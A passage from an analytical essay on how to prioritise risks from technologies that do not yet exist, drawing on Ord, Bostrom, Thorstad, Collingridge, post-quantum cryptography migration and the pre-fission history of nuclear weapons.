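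Suppose the planner's prior for alarms of this kind is 0.5%, and the planner weights it equally with the 3% estimate for B. The estimate for B then falls to 1.75%, and B still comes first. A overtakes B only when the 3% estimate gets less than about a fifth of the weight. The same adjustment can raise an estimate. Toby Ord, commenting under Karnofsky's post, agreed with adjusting towards a prior and said he would move a below-average estimate upwards. A sceptic who puts B at 0.01% on a hunch should therefore move towards 0.5%.

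Choosing the prior is the hard part. Fabricators could be compared with all new machines, all new weapons or all predictions of disaster. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much such assumptions can matter. He took a health programme that seemed to save a life for $100 and assumed that this put it in the top 5%. The prior would be about $4,500 a life if the middle 95% of such charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

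Ranking options by estimated value also creates a problem. In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that people who choose the highest-ranked option should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, an online summary, quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

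A ranking of dangers can be distorted in the same way. Imagine ten dangers that each have a true probability of 1%. Researchers measure five of them exactly, but their estimates for the other five are either 0.2% or 1.8%, with equal chance. In 31 cases out of 32, at least one of the poorly understood dangers will be estimated at 1.8% and top the list, although all ten are equally likely. An exotic technology could therefore lead a ranking only because its estimate is imprecise. One remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used and which a statistician's blog post, also titled *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), discusses. Researchers estimate all the values together and pull each one towards the rest, most strongly where the evidence is weakest.

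Risks from undeveloped technology will often need a large correction of this kind. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones. Evidence about very old dangers can also be poor. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites one estimate that volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material once in 1.1 million years, and another that they do so once in 17,000 years, about 65 times as often. The stratospheric spraying system would pose a fairly well-understood danger even though nobody has built it. The size of the correction should therefore depend on the quality of the evidence, and whether the technology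 exists is only a partial guide to that quality.

### Unknown odds

Some people dislike unknown probabilities as such. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This attitude might seem to favour working on familiar dangers.

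The effect of a planner's dislike of unknown odds depends on what is unknown. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from B is between 0.5% and 10%, and a cautious planner wants to improve the worst case. A unit of effort on B would cut the worst-case chance from 10% to 9.5%, about ten times the gain from working on A. In this case, the planner's dislike of unknown odds raises the priority of B.

Now suppose we know the probabilities but not how effective the work would be, so that a unit of effort might cut B by 10% or by nothing. The same cautious planner would choose A, because in the worst case effort spent on B achieves nothing. That would be a reason to favour A even after estimating the average effect, but it would apply equally to an untested remedy for an existing danger, such as a new kind of arms treaty.

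### Low tractability

Tractability is the reason for ranking B lower that is most closely connected with missing technology. Engineers can't test a defence against a machine that doesn't exist, and they may prepare for the wrong design. In the worked example, A comes first if a unit of effort reduces B by less than about 1.6% of its current level. At 1%, the gain from working on B would be only 0.03 points.

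However, the planner has already allowed for the untested defence by lowering the figure from 5% to 1%. Reducing B's priority again because the defence is untested would also be double counting. A missing technology does not always make prevention harder, since people can sometimes agree not to develop it, which they can no longer do once the knowledge has spread. If the work would be easier later, that may be a reason to wait, but that is a question about timing.

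### Tiny probabilities

Price answered Pascal's mugging by relying on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, while Karnofsky answers it mathematically. Suppose the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a stranger claims that handing over some money would have a value of X. The claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Combining the claim with this prior gives an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of a million about one millionth. A naive calculation that gave the stranger a 0.01% chance of being right would value the last claim at 100.

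On this account, the more extravagant an unsupported claim is, the less it should influence anyone. But this result depends on assuming a normal distribution, in which extreme values are extraordinarily rare. Ord replied that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution fits the mugger's case. If enormous effects are more common than those distributions imply, an enormous claim should be scaled down less.

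Philosophers disagree about what to do when a probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that refusing to let a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh a modest but guaranteed one has worse implications than allowing it. People who refuse may have to reject very attractive trade-offs, or let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how it is divided up. A 3% chance over 50 years is less than two in a million per day, so someone who looked at each day separately could dismiss it.

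Whichever side is right, the dispute gives no special reason to rank B below A. A 3% chance is far from tiny. If what matters is the difference one unit of effort makes, that difference is about 1 in 670 for B and 1 in 2,000 for A, so a threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude work on A first. Worries about tiny probabilities apply more naturally to extinction from an asteroid impact, which needs no new technology.

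### What a long record of survival can show

Risks from new technology may also deserve priority over natural ones, because humanity's long survival suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes has been constant at μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 they would have had one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, which suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. These limits include natural dangers that nobody has identified, since our ancestors faced those too.

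Only survivors can look back at such a record, so it might partly reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species needs to develop science. In the simplest, science depends on a single step that can happen by chance at any time, and correcting for the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if early science is almost impossible. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

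The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. New conditions can also make an old danger worse. Modern travel, for example, could spread a natural disease much further than in the past.

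Nuclear weapons already exist, but the record of survival gives very little reassurance about them. If they had carried a 2.8% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about one chance in ten of reaching 2026. The argument therefore separates old dangers from recent ones, and it gives no reason to put fabricators ahead of nuclear weapons. A technology that does not exist yet has no record, so past survival sets no upper limit on its risk, though this does not show that the risk is high.

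Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this relies far more on speculation. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, says that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. But it also notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments in which humans live.

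### Ord's estimates

The table gives Ord's estimates, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of existential catastrophe from these dangers over the following 100 years. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord said that none of the four main figures had changed much, and he gave only the direction of each change.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
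| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not given separately |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not given |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Not given |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, for pandemics in general |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Not given |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

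Almost all of his one-in-six total comes from the last four rows, which depend mostly on technology that did not exist when he wrote. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an otherwise admiring review, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. It also notes that Ord does not define unaligned AI exactly, so readers cannot tell whether his figure for it includes deliberate misuse.

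Ord's account of the changes shows two ways a risk estimate can move. Climate risk fell partly because people had reduced the danger by getting on course to emit less carbon than in the worst scenarios. It also fell because scientists narrowed the likely range, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and so learned that extreme warming was less likely than people had feared.

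The change in AI is a harder case for anyone estimating a technology's harm in advance. Ord's book focused on systems that act to achieve goals, like the game-playing programs that led the field at the time. Language models later replaced them at the forefront, and Ord observed that these are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply. He expected that people would be able to turn them into powerful agents, and developers have since done so. A forecaster can correctly predict a technology and still have to revise the chance of catastrophe because it arrives in a different form than expected.

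The estimate for unforeseen risks is the hardest to defend, because nobody can examine dangers that have not been described. Ord nevertheless rated these risks together as more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If weak evidence is a reason to move an estimate towards a prior, this estimate should move the most. Specific defences against unforeseen risks are impossible, but general ones, such as watching for new dangers, might help.

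### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives one reason to worry about inventions that nobody has foreseen. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

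Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear fission. Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A physicist who discovered this could hardly persuade others to stop their research without revealing why, and someone else would eventually make the same discovery. Governments might ban glass and search people's homes, but many cities would probably still be destroyed.

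Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first makes large changes, including far stronger policing and global governance. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He argues that some technologies would be so dangerous that protective surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented them.

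A long run of harmless inventions is weaker evidence than it seems that later ones will be harmless too. Suppose that none of the first N inventions was a black ball, and that every invention has the same small chance of being one. If that chance were about 2.3 divided by N, the probability of having avoided a black ball so far would be 10%, and the next N inventions would have a 90% chance of including one. Past experience therefore makes such a high rate somewhat unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones, past experience is an even poorer guide to their risk.

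The urn analogy does not give a probability for any particular technology. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That is enough to justify studying new technologies for signs of danger. It is much weaker support for worldwide surveillance, which would certainly impose very large burdens to prevent a catastrophe of unknown probability.

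### Whether higher risk makes prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the risks*, that many estimates of existential risk are too high. In *High risk, low reward* he instead accepts a high estimate for the sake of argument and shows that it can weaken the case for prevention.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. In the first case people escape a greater danger now, but they still face a 20% risk in every later century.

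Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth a tenth as much when the background risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Thorstad's result also holds if life improves over time. If each century's value grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries at a background risk of 20%, but 49,950 at 0.2%.

None of this changes the order of A and B, because removing a percentage point from either risk saves the same expected future. Thorstad's argument is about how both compare with other good causes, such as reducing poverty. The claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important needs a further assumption, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, lists three reasons for expecting it that Thorstad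 finds unconvincing: humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets.

In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader objected that the paper leaves to a footnote the possibility that AI will manage all other risks, which is why many people believe in a time of perils. Another calculated that even an AI that permanently halved a risk of 20% a century would only raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine. A third, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever, since people who had discovered nearly all the technology there is could build defences against the known dangers without worrying that a new invention would surprise them. If inventing is like drawing balls from an urn, as Bostrom describes it, the danger would then last only until the unfamiliar balls ran out, but nobody knows how many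 are left or whether a defence exists for each.

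## Whether to prepare now or wait for the technology

A year of work on home fabricators might achieve far more in 2050 than it would now, or far less. The comparison between A and B left out this possibility by treating effort as equally useful at any time. A planner who accepts that the fabricator deserves part of the budget still has to decide when to spend it, and may have good reason to postpone the work without discounting the risk any further.

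### The value of waiting

The best reason to postpone work on a distant technology is that people will know more later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to reduce it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most important risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. By waiting, she would have chosen her problem better and might have had better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

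The technology may also never arrive, in which case a planner who waited has saved the whole cost.

Ord's reasons for starting early mostly concern other kinds of work. A field moving in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent persuading others to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth slows once the most receptive people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, skills and supporters because people can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter.

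Some research may also have to start early because it has many stages that must be done in order. Ord compares this to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was least certain about this reason, since the business examples he knew of suggested a delay of a couple of years at most.

He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting a course and building up resources, and doing more of the specific research afterward. For AI, he relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That seemed to leave plenty of time, but the plan would work badly if the technology came early.

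### A prepare-or-wait calculation

Suppose that a technology arrives with probability p and then causes a loss of 100. Preparing now costs 1 and prevents 50 of that loss if the technology arrives. Preparing on arrival also costs 1, but prevents only 20 because there is less time. A planner who acts now gains 50p − 1 on average. A planner who waits pays only if the technology arrives, and gains 20p − p, or 19p. Acting now is better when

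50p − 1 > 19p

which means when p is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. If preparation cost 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 25%. Lowering p further because the technology doesn't exist yet would be double counting.

Nearsightedness raises the threshold. If there is a 50% chance that early work will prepare for the wrong design and save nothing, its average saving falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to about 17%. If that chance is above 60%, waiting is better even when the technology is certain to arrive.

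This assumes that the planner has only one attempt. In many cases, a planner who discovers that the early work was useless could spend another 1 on arrival and still save 20. The option of trying again makes early work much easier to justify:

| Chance that early work is useless | Threshold for p with one attempt | Threshold for p with a second attempt on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
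| 25% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6.5% |
| 75% | Waiting always wins | 12.9% |
| 90% | Waiting always wins | 32.3% |

A planner can also watch for signs that the technology is getting closer. Suppose that watching costs 0.1 and that, if the technology is coming, there is a 50% chance of noticing early enough to save the full 50. Otherwise, the planner prepares when the technology arrives. If we ignore false signs, the average gain is 34p − 0.1, and watching is the best choice when p is between about 0.7% and 5.6%. If the signs always came in time, watching would be better than acting now for any p below 90%. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much notice people will get.

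### Preparing for an early arrival

Planners rarely know when a technology will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this uncertainty is a reason to do more specific work early. If a danger arrives in 50 years, many people will have had time to work on it, but if it arrives in ten, only people working now can help. An extra researcher may therefore make more difference in the early scenario, even if that scenario is less likely.

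His model assumes that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth about 100 times as much in the smaller group. Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI, comparing human-level systems that arrive within 20 years with ones that arrive 20 to 70 years from now:

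value of work on early arrival ÷ value of work on late arrival = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of today's work to early arrival ÷ its relevance to late arrival) × (total resources for late arrival ÷ total resources for early arrival)

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work on it was about three times as valuable. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, and that this growth continues until the solution is needed. The ratio then fell to about 0.66, making work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

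These figures are too rough to rank the two kinds of work. Each median came from only five to eight people. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that early arrival might be getting too little attention.

The assumption that later problems will receive more resources was at least reasonable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that funding in effective altruism, a movement that supports much AGI safety research, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, funding grows more than sixfold in six years.

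Cotton-Barratt also noticed a reason why people might neglect the possibility that a technology will arrive early. Someone can reasonably give early arrival a 1% chance, but in most of the 99 cases out of 100 where it doesn't happen, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been almost zero. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards.

Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument to his essay and accepted that the effect could be large. His more recent *Broad Timelines* argues that people should plan for deeply uncertain dates instead of waiting for certainty, and that this uncertainty should affect how a whole community divides its work.

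### Collingridge's dilemma

There is less reason to wait if a technology gets harder to control as it spreads. David Collingridge, who studied how societies govern technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first, people can still change a technology's direction, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the harms are clear, the economy and people's lives depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

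People who wait may lose the chance to act, but people who act early may control the wrong thing. Collingridge's answer to this dilemma was to preserve the ability to correct mistakes. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted people to keep several technical options open and design systems that tolerate error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. By the same reasoning, a planner who knows little about a future danger should prefer preparations that are easy to change.

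The record since 1980 suggests that late control is often possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology can cause harm through a familiar mechanism. Regulators don't have to understand every detail of a new factory to predict what its emissions will do. Even in these cases, control often comes late, but it tends to catch up. People bought cars by the million before anyone cleaned up the exhaust.

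Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, yet the article counts it as a success, partly because engineers could build in several layers of protection. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and was projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010.

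Control is harder when the mechanism of harm is new or the technology is diffuse and poorly defined. The article also acknowledges that catching up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. This is a serious limitation for existential risks, because no one would be left to catch up after extinction.

### Quantum computers and the secrets people send today

Governments are preparing for a machine that nobody has built, one that could break current encryption. Much of the internet relies on RSA, which is secure because existing computers would take impossibly long to factor very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor them quickly, but nobody has yet built one large and reliable enough to break the keys in ordinary use.

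The harm from a quantum computer can begin before it is built, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until the computer can decrypt them. The Hacker News (2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. Better encryption introduced once the computer exists can't protect those copies. If late preparation saved nothing, the threshold for acting now in the earlier calculation would fall to 2%.

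The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether people are starting too late. They are if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until the machine

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs eight years to replace its encryption, and a machine that can break its current encryption will arrive in 15 years. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the hospital is three years late. Records it sends in the first five years will no longer need protection when the machine arrives, but records it sends between the fifth and eighth years will still need it. To protect all its records, the hospital would have to replace its encryption within five years or have started three years ago.

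Nobody knows when the machine will arrive, so the hospital has to consider the chance that it arrives within 18 years. If exposure would be disastrous and migration is fairly cheap, even a small chance may justify starting now.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, usually allow more time to prepare. A forger needs the machine at the moment of the forgery, so only the migration period counts, and the hospital would have seven years to spare. Equipment that its owners can't update is an exception. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA warned in December 2026 that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. This is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma.

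The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption has fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, under similar hardware assumptions. Most of the improvement came from better algorithms and error correction. The date when RSA can be broken can therefore move closer without any advance in hardware, and someone who tracks only hardware may miss the change.

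### How long the defence has taken

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers. *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) recounts that the internet company Cloudflare started exploring them the next year. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and one built on different mathematics. Producing the standards took nearly eight years, much longer than the couple of years in Ord's business examples, and organisations then had to install them.

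The US government has brought forward its deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key agreement, and until the end of 2031 to do the same for digital signatures. The previous federal target was 2035. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* gives later dates for the G7 and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

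| Who is migrating | Date |
|---|---|
| US national security systems, new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Important US federal systems, key agreement | 31 December 2030 |
| Important US federal systems, signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| G7 target | 2034 |
| UK target | 2035 |

More countries are setting their own dates for migrating to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) found 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions and observed that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

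By Mosca's test, if an agency finishes migrating at the end of 2030, data that must stay secret for ten years is safe as long as the machine arrives after 2040. With the old 2035 target, the machine would have had to arrive after 2045. Even the new American deadline for key agreement comes 14 years after NIST's original request, so a government that waited for the machine before starting could leave its data exposed for more than a decade.

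### What early testing bought

NIST also asked for more signature schemes in 2022. One candidate was HAWK, whose security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST kept asking outsiders to attack the candidates, including through Liu's (2025) *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among those advancing.

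Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK found by the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

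The attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing costs, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours later, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Nobody had to replace any equipment, because HAWK was still a candidate. If the flaw had emerged after governments and companies installed the scheme, they would have had to migrate again.

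HAWK also gives some support to waiting. Human experts had examined it for two years without finding this attack, and the model that found it did not exist when NIST asked for candidates. Later researchers had a better tool, as Ord would expect, but they could use it on HAWK only because somebody had already designed the scheme.

A more important check on the early work came in November 2026. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack would currently need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The attack matters because security would grow much more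 slowly than people had believed if designers scaled the schemes up in a certain way. The group expects someone to improve the attack, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards in use.

Some of the preparation could therefore be wasted. CIRG still recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems so their owners can replace a scheme quickly. This matches Collingridge's advice about correcting mistakes, and it preserves the chance of a second attempt, which made early work worthwhile in the calculation.

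Encryption is an unusually favourable case for early preparation. Defenders know from Shor's result what a quantum computer could do, they can test much of their defence with existing computers and mathematics, and part of the harm occurs before the quantum computer is built. People who worry about fabricators have none of these advantages. They have to justify early work by long lead times or the chance to influence the technology's design, and they should expect more of that work to be wasted.

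### Waiting for checkpoints

In 2023, Richards and colleagues proposed a more specific form of waiting, with checkpoints for deciding when AI's risk should become a higher priority. They expect AI to need people until machines run the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, so they count each major step towards a fully automated economy as a checkpoint. They also include the building of autonomous weapons of mass destruction by governments and the expansion of AI's infrastructure. By December 2026, people still ran most of the physical economy, and no government had publicly given an AI independent control of nuclear or biological weapons. The infrastructure had expanded enormously, but Richards and colleagues had not said how much expansion should raise the risk's priority, so it was unclear whether that growth should change anything. They were probably right that full automation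 would be visible, but AI can also advance quickly. Anthropic reports that language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A defence like the new encryption standards takes much longer than that to prepare, so a checkpoint is worth waiting for only if people can measure when they have reached it and still have time to finish the defence.

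## Nuclear weapons: warnings before fission was discovered

Cryptographers have known since 1994 how a quantum computer could break their codes. People who worried about atomic bombs in the early twentieth century knew much less about how such a weapon could work. They knew that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, but nobody knew of a process that could release it quickly, and many physicists doubted that one existed.

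### Wells, Rutherford and "moonshine"

In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagined a war in which atomic bombs destroyed the world's great cities. Unlike real atomic bombs, Wells's were small and burned indefinitely. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* counts the novel as a moderately good example of early action, but says it is unclear whether Wells meant to reduce the danger or just wanted to write about it.

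Rutherford mentioned the novel in a lecture that April and said that controlling the release of atomic energy did not look promising, since every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed. In 1932 two physicists in his Cambridge laboratory split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experiment would use about six million times as much energy as it released.

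In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. This was true of the means he had, though the remark is now famous as a failed prediction. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) also report in *Nuclear Fission* that around 1930 Rutherford had privately told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence.

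Other scientists did make predictions, and some were badly wrong. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that people would reach the Moon before they could use atomic energy. In January 1936, less than three years before the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr said that the prospect of using atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

### What a chain reaction needs

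Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, and that autumn he thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could enter two more nuclei, which would release four. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have involved roughly as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains.

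Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and others are lost when a nucleus absorbs them without releasing more. The reaction therefore grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one neutron in the next step. With an average of 1.1, a thousand neutrons become about 117,000 after 50 steps, but with an average of 0.9 only about five remain. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the reaction dies out below a critical size.

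Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, although he had no evidence that any element released more free neutrons than it absorbed. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after he wrote that the process might produce bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

### Whether it was reasonable to dismiss the patent

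The historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. In one of its examples, carbon absorbs two neutrons stuck together and releases one. Beryllium then absorbs that neutron and releases another pair. Each step leads to only one more, so the reaction never grows. Nobody had shown that such pairs existed, either. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two free ones, but that reaction uses up energy. Wellerstein thinks it was completely reasonable in 1934 or 1935 to dismiss the patent as too speculative to worry about.

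A commenter named Gene objected that this undersells Szilard. Gene pointed out that Szilard had named uranium, the right answer, as one of three candidate elements, and had written that he could produce an explosion if the material was thicker than a critical value. The beryllium mistake came from atomic masses that other physicists had measured wrongly. Gene added that Szilard's colleagues had not read the application, so its mistakes could not explain their doubts. They believed atomic energy was impossible.

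Wellerstein replied that Gene was picking the correct parts out of a much larger number of wrong ones. Szilard had suggested uranium because it is radioactive, but radioactivity does not show that neutrons can set off a chain reaction in an element.

Wellerstein seems right about the patent, since a reader in 1934 could not have known which parts to believe. But Gene's point about the colleagues matters too, because British physicists also showed no enthusiasm for Szilard's plan to fire neutrons at one element after another and see whether any released more than it absorbed, which would have been much cheaper than building a bomb. When Grace asked Wellerstein about this plan in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he said it "wasn't a terrible idea", though he did not think Szilard was an especially clever experimentalist. The evidence was too weak to justify military preparations,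 but it could have justified a modest search for such an element.

Research that shows whether a danger is real can also bring it closer, so it may be fortunate that nobody paid for the search. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split it without realising. Pearson (2015) argues in *On the belated discovery of fission* that a series of missteps delayed the discovery until the eve of the Second World War and probably changed the course of history. Gene thinks Szilard would have noticed the extra neutrons if he had tested uranium himself. That might have given every government, including Germany's, several more years to work on a bomb.

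### From fission to the bomb

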